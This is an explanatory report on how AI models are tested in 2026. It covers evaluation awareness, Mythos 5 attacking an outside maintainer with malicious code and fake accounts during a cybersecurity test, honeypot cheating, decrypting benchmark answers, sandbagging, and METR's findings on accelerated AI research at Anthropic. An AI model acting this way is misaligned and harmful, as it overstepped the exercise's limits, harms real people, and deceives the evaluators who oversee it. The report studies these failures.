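Even if an agent succeeds at a task, the company using it may not gain much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the developers' public activity with records of which AI tools each person used, and compared adopters with similar developers before and after adoption.

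Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous ones. The increase was much smaller at later stages of development, and most of the extra code did not lead to additional releases. MIT Sloan reports that developers produced 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. Quartz (2026), describing the same working paper, reports a 741% rise in lines of code and a 20% rise in releases.

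Demirer and colleagues explain this as a weak-link problem. People still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it, and those steps hold back the rest. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and values below 1 mean that each needs the other. A standard production formula with equal weights shows what a value of 0.25 implies:

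output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work done with AI and H is the work that people still do, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with them a large increase in coding can produce an increase in releases close to the one in the data.

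The study is a limited guide to the newest models because it appeared in May 2026, before many of the systems discussed here. Developers who adopted AI tools early may also have differed from those who did not, and a count of releases does not measure how much each release contains. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. Usage may have failed to rise partly because people have limited time for apps, which better programming cannot change.

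### What a benchmark horizon predicts

A longer benchmark horizon is fairly good evidence that a newer model will also do better on real tasks of the same general kind. METR's horizons and OpenAI's internal success rates both rose quickly during 2026, although OpenAI's rates are uncertain because they depend on which tasks were delegated.

A model's published time horizon is a poor guide to what an employer can hand over to it. If that horizon is a working week, OpenAI's and Naam's figures suggest the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an experienced employee about two hours, and an 80% chance on one that takes about 12 minutes. Those figures come from one company and would differ for other kinds of work. METR's horizon can't usefully predict performance on research that depends on choosing the right question or the right measure of success, because METR's tasks don't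 test those choices. Predicting output also requires other information, including how much time people have to review what agents produce.

To convert benchmark hours to working hours better, researchers would need a random sample of real tasks from several companies, and the time each task takes the employees who normally do it. They could then run the same models on those tasks and on TH2, and have people judge whether the results were good enough to use.

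## Models that recognise a test

All the tests described so far rely on a model behaving the same way during a test as it does in ordinary use. Their results can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Some of the newest models now routinely recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on the institute's tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI put a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 through an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be under evaluation. That figure counts runs in which the model raised the idea and dropped it the same as runs in which it was certain.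 It comes from a single test and does not show that the model's behaviour changed.

Even so, suspicion this common makes a good result hard to use. Anthropic said in November that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion more often than its other recent models, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's report on the release. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and sees no misconduct. If the model took every run for real work, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the rate of misconduct was below about 1%. If the model voiced suspicion in 96% of runs, only 12 would be free of it, and from those 12 the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 22%.

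### How evaluators detect it

Researchers usually check whether a model recognises a test by reading the reasoning it writes while it works and counting the runs in which it mentions one. They can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried both methods on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and got very different results. The model raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked an open-ended question about the task's purpose.

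The true rate could be between these two figures or outside them. The 2% may be too low because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The 45% may be too high because asking a model about a task's purpose can suggest an idea it did not have while working. It could also be too low because a model's answers about itself may be inaccurate.

Written reasoning can also overstate how often models recognise a test. In the same study, models often wrote at one point that a website was real and at another that it was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, models reasoned that they were in a simulation, although the work was real. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that visible reasoning is becoming a less informative guide to what models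 are doing.

Anthropic tries to detect unspoken recognition of a test by examining the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This standard is stricter than AISI's, so the 43% and the 96% do not conflict. But the judge may misread the internal states, and cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

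Comparing how a model behaves in realistic and artificial settings measures that effect more directly. If a model behaves worse in real use than in an obvious test, it may be because it recognised the test. The comparison misses the effect if the model also recognises the realistic setting as a test, because it will then behave the same way in both. The comparison can also show an effect that isn't there if the settings differ in some other way, such as task difficulty.

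### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

The best-documented case began as an accident in AISI's own testing. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

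In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. During the attack, the model referred to its targets as "personas", as if AISI had invented them.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI investigated whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. One was that the accounts were outside the authorised targets, and another was that an attack would affect real people. In one set of trials, the model resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while an offline simulator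 responded to its actions. In the other set, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued to prepare or attempt the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed with an order not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays (12%), although with so few replays the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The order therefore had a large effect, while facts about the victim had no detectable effect.

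### What the answers are worth as evidence

The researchers ran the same trials on other models. When asked, most of them consistently answered that the attack would harm real people, yet all but Opus 5.5 often continued it. Their answers therefore did little to distinguish models that often attacked from one that never did, just as scores on a saturated benchmark do little to distinguish models of different ability.

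The results also depended on how and when the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the clear mismatch between answers and conduct appeared in three models instead of six. The longer Mythos 5 had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although an AI judge concluded that in 18 of 25 runs, what the model had seen in the meantime suggested the maintainer was real.

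Many of the model's reasons were poor. It took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. It sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign of a made-up world, though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion would have allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks encourages it, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to check.

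A correct answer to a question about conduct shows that the model is capable of working out what it should do, but is weak evidence that it will act that way during a long, difficult task. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, whose definition of capability appears in the first section, makes this argument about questionnaires in general. Questionnaires are still useful for exposing problems, since a model that calls such an attack acceptable has failed even the easier test. The AISI study covers only cybersecurity exercises, so the size of the mismatch between answers and behaviour elsewhere is unknown.

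### False assurance about conduct

A model can have two suspicions about a test, and they distort the result in opposite directions. If it believes the people and computers around it are fake, it may do things it would not do to real ones, and the test overstates the danger. If it believes someone is checking its behaviour, it may behave unusually well, and the test gives false assurance.

Both suspicions appear in a larger evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues, which placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5. These later models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts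 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. In 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously when a model describes its surroundings as fake, because Mythos 5 also described a real person as fake.

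In September 2025, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* described a training method that made reasoning models scheme much less, but noted that part of the gain came from the models' awareness that they were being tested. AISI later found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test.

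None of these results isolates the effect of awareness, because researchers did not control what the models believed. Two experiments in November 2026 came closer by telling models about the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

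This is the best evidence that suspecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. The OpenAI researchers also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. These tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were in practice.

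The other experiment points the opposite way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task set up to tempt a model into cheating. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scorer, which suggests that its good record on honeypots does not extend to all other tasks. peralice did the work in a couple of days, reports the effect of the line in only one environment and calls the findings very tentative.

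The two experiments may be compatible. The line that peralice added states that the benchmark measures *behaviour*, which comes close to naming the objective, and naming the objective is what mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's study. The models also differ, and Fable 5.1 barely reacted to a line that greatly changed Fable 5.2's behaviour. However, being told about a test is not quite the same as suspecting one. Fable 5.2 may have suspected the honeypot in some runs without the added line, in which case the drop from 34% to 7% understates the effect.

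The evidence that alignment tests give false assurance is therefore moderate. Awareness of being tested changed the behaviour of at least one recent model in a direct experiment, and it could plausibly explain some of the improvement in others. Nobody has shown that the newest models generally behave worse in real use than in alignment tests, or measured how much worse.

### Deliberate underperformance

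A model could also recognise a capability test and fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would matter most for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers may not add extra safeguards to a model that scores low. An Anthropic risk assessment lists sandbagging with relevant capabilities, such as keeping secrets, and lists evaluation awareness separately under alignment.

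The evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately hide abilities during tests, is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues' examples of models doing worse under evaluation show that sandbagging is possible, but none of the 2026 studies described above found a frontier model hiding an ability. Sandbagging is also harder than behaving well for an evaluator, because the model would have to produce a believably low score without revealing the plan in its reasoning.

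Recognising a capability test can raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) documents a case involving BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers instead of finding them by searching.

A suspiciously low score can also have an innocent cause. Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests when they misunderstood the objective, and an observer who saw only the scores might have suspected sandbagging. Evaluators could compare a model's result on a dangerous task with what its other scores, such as its Epoch Capabilities Index score, would predict. A large shortfall would justify a closer look but would not prove intent, because models also have real weaknesses. If a model underperformed on every related test, the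 comparison would not reveal it.

### Making tests harder to recognise

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that companies remove information about specific tests and oversight methods from the training data for potentially dangerous models. A model would be less likely to recognise a honeypot that its training data did not describe. Cam says the case rests heavily on intuition and still needs experiments. Filtering would also do little to disguise a scenario that looks artificial in itself, such as a company whose employees leave passwords and incriminating emails where the agent can easily find them.

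Replaying real work avoids some of that artificiality. When Järviniemi and colleagues continued the record of the actual incident, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the runs they checked. But GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

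## Assessing Anthropic's Mythos models when tests give no upper bound

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, it can be too capable for the tests to find its limits. METR had this problem in 2026, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 before their release. (Fable is the same model with stricter safeguards, for general use.) METR wanted to know how far each model could automate AI research and development (R&D). If AI does much of the work of building better AI, progress could speed up before anyone outside the company notices.

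### From METR's own tests to Anthropic's records

In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set chosen to give a quick upper bound. The model did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not find an upper bound and said it would need more hard tasks to get one from testing alone.

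Mythos 5 made mistakes, such as occasionally misreading nuanced instructions. Clearer instructions might fix those misreadings, so they are poor evidence of a limit. METR concluded that the model was an advance roughly in line with the trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and said a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from the company.

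METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, relying mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks its AI R&D. METR also had ten working days to test the model, but used its own tests only as a supplement. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 at training a small language model quickly, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it for similar tasks. It performed below expert level at rating conceptual arguments and at Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

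METR tentatively concluded that these abilities were not enough to fully automate AI R&D or drastically accelerate it. METR also used a source that it said it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper bound.

METR's question had also changed by the time it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. No test of the model can answer the second question, because it is about how fast the company has been working.

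METR (2026) calls Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI R&D. The evidence again came from the small-model training task, a questionnaire and an interview. METR made these observations on 23 September, but its summary came out nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November.

Company records can cover what a ten-day test cannot, such as how useful a model is to the people who work with it every day. But the company being assessed supplies those records. The 212 benchmarks also give no upper bound if the model scores near the maximum on all the relevant ones. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, although METR wrote the first drafts and approved the final text.

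### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to evaluate its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 restates the policy's threshold for automated AI R&D. Anthropic reaches it if the company determines that either of these conditions holds:

- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
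- There is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI R&D.

In September, Anthropic judged that neither condition held. Its main evidence on substitution was the experience of its own staff, who found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions.

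Anthropic also used an internal test called CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although employees found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5. Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated R&D tests, because recent models have beaten the best human results on them.

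Anthropic judges whether acceleration is dramatic by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It did not see one, but acknowledged that its indicators lag, which makes a very recent change hard to detect.

In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate R&D before being able to fully automate it.

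Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the next risk report, from August. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

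The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so the public wording could easily reassure readers more than the evidence justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls an "early warning threshold", which a model can cross without being an immediate danger.

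### Eleven weeks of access

METR got much more evidence between 12 August and 29 October, when it assessed whether AI R&D at Anthropic had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

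Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which uses the company's internal benchmark results. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

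The interval understates the true uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

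METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Interviewees gave both kinds of explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

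In informal Slack polls, staff also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, they would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast, because an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still wait days for a training run.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the result. The title refers to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, but METR's finding is narrower than that might suggest. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

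### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR carried out the assessment, concludes from it and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The policy's wording gives her a good argument. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and most of the increase comes from AI, then automation has led to a large acceleration. The policy does not also require AI to be able to replace researchers, because either condition is enough.

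Anthropic's working test is stricter because it requires AI alone to double the pace of progress, and METR's central estimates fall slightly short of that. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.74 times (2^0.8) if the causes multiply rather than add. For AI alone to double the pace, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.3 or 2.4. METR's range includes those figures, but it also includes 1.3, at which AI alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

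The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the overall pace must double, with AI as the main cause, or whether AI's own contribution must double it. METR's best estimate puts Anthropic at the threshold on the first reading and a little short on the second. The faster pace must also be "sustained". Scores had been rising faster for about a year by October 2026, but METR attributes much of the early increase to other causes, so the part due to AI may be quite recent.

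Anthropic has not adopted Cotra's reading, and decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects that decision in light of METR's findings. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to quantify.

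METR's evidence makes it reasonable to think Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but is too imprecise to prove it. A company that wanted an early warning could treat that uncertainty as a reason to act. Anthropic's policy leaves that choice to Anthropic, because the threshold depends on what the company determines.

### A one-time jump or a steeper trend

In September, Anthropic explained its high AECI scores differently, interpreting the large improvement with Mythos Preview as a "one-time event" that raised the trend line without making later progress faster. A one-time jump adds a fixed amount to forecasts of progress, whereas a steeper trend would add more over time.

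A one-time jump in scores can easily look like a steeper trend. Suppose models come out at regular intervals and their scores rise by 15 points a year, but a jump halfway through one year adds 10 points to the score of every later model. A straight line fitted to that year's scores would rise by about 30 points. The pace would seem to have doubled, even though scores rose at 15 points a year both before and after the jump.

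Scores from later models can distinguish the two explanations, but a few public models are not enough. dprkay, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's factor of 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in June, and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 twelve weeks later, a gain of 2.5 points. Over twelve weeks, the earlier trend predicts a gain of about 3.5 points and the recent trend about 6.7. The actual gain is closer to the earlier trend, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so the comparison is weak evidence.

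METR could also use scores from models that Anthropic had not released. It dated each of these models by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which put internal and public models on the same timeline. Brinsa reports that the extra models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, but thinks the internal ones rule it out.

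The trend may have both jumped and become steeper. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with several trend lines. One version has a jump when the Mythos models arrive and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Another, which assumes Mythos Preview took ten weeks to affect Anthropic's research, gives 1.69. Both figures are below METR's estimate of 1.9 but inside its confidence interval, so the alternative lines still show acceleration, though less of it.

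dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. That would mean progress was still accelerating at the end of the period, which is a more worrying possibility than a single change of slope. But the error bars are wide enough that the pattern could also be noise. Benchmark makers may also affect the line by writing new tests in response to the latest models, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

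METR's confidence about training compute does not fully rule out a jump. Anthropic could have kept total compute growing steadily while using less than usual on one group of models and more on the next. dprkay suggests this might explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. Checking this would require knowing how much compute was used for each model, which the public does not know.

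### The AI Futures Project moves its forecast to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. By November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

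Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment the biggest single reason for the change. They convert its estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration in progress due to AI, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Because progress also depends on computing power, researchers' output would have to rise by more than 1.7-fold to produce this acceleration. If progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, for example, output would have to rise about 2.9-fold.

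The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its R&D is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group also took its full forecasting model, kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and got a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the simulations also had to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May.

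The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use Anthropic's own records and the full model depends directly on METR's estimate. If the true overall acceleration is 1.3, AI's contribution in November was about 1.2, the same figure the group used for May, and there is much less reason for the shift.

The group's earlier forecasts also deserve some weight. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be accelerating progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. A result that unlikely may mean that the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues are investigating why. It may also mean that METR's estimate is somewhat too high, which would be unsurprising given its range. Moving the forecasts earlier makes sense, but confidence in a particular month is hard to justify.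 The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and it acknowledges that the modelling may contain errors.

### What an outsider can check

METR published the AECI chart, so anyone can redraw its trend lines, as dprkay did. But outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, because these come from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The scores are also not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public index.

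Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which Bot Mutiny reports include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvement in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks are particularly important for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

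Anthropic says it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and publishing such information could make the problem worse. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its honesty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

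METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

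Anthropic's interests are mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, or worry them if it showed that the company had crossed a safety threshold.

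Public data can support a rough estimate without METR's access. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. The calculation relies on a figure that Anthropic chose to publish, and it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

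Future AECI scores will offer a better test if Anthropic keeps publishing them. If the trend has steepened from 15 to 29 points a year, the gap between new models and the old trend line should grow by 14 points a year, whereas if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, the gap should stay about the same. Six months of releases would probably not be enough to tell, because the expected difference of seven points is about the size of the error in a single score. After a year, the difference should be fairly clear.

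## How laws and company rules use test results

Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed its threshold for automated research. The European Union and three US states have now passed laws that impose duties on developers. The laws differ in which models they cover, who sees the test results and what officials can do about a bad result, but all of them leave most of the testing to developers.

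### Four laws, two of them in force

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models most heavily when they have "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can try to rebut the presumption. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, though the Act does not name a benchmark. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

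A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, and to bring in outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code also asks for enough effort on elicitation to reduce the risk that evaluators underestimate a model or that the model deceives them.

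Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares three state laws that closely resemble one another: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also follow the framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model.

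| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who tests | Developer; usually outside evaluators too, under the Code | Developer | Developer | Developer; an outside auditor checks compliance |
| Who sees results | AI Office gets a full report | Public and state get summaries | Public and state get summaries | Public and state get summaries; auditor sees unredacted documents |
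| What officials can do | Test, restrict or recall a model; fine up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine up to $1 million per violation | Fine up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fine up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

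In December 2026, only the European and Californian rules apply. Their penalties differ greatly. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and an even smaller share for the biggest developers. The Commission is the only one of these authorities that can take a model off the market, and even it does not approve models before release.

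### Why laws count computing power

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens of training text, then multiply by six. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes about 10^26 operations. Training it would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three months at 40% of their peak speed. A project of that size is expensive and hard to hide, and it leaves records that an official can check without any knowledge of benchmarks.

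Compute is also a rough guide to capability, since models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. But as methods improve, the same level of ability takes less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. The new model would then fall outside all three state laws. New models of that ability would stay above the European threshold until a little over three years from now.

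Training compute also doesn't account for how people use a model. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores keep rising with larger token budgets, so two users can get very different abilities from one model with no change in its legal status. Better scaffolds have the same effect. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The threshold can also catch a weaker model whose training used a lot of compute inefficiently.

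Under the EU Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that passed 10^26 operations and had cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version drops the cost test. It also replaces a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to audit, but it is an even weaker indicator of capability than compute. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and few customers would escape the main duties.

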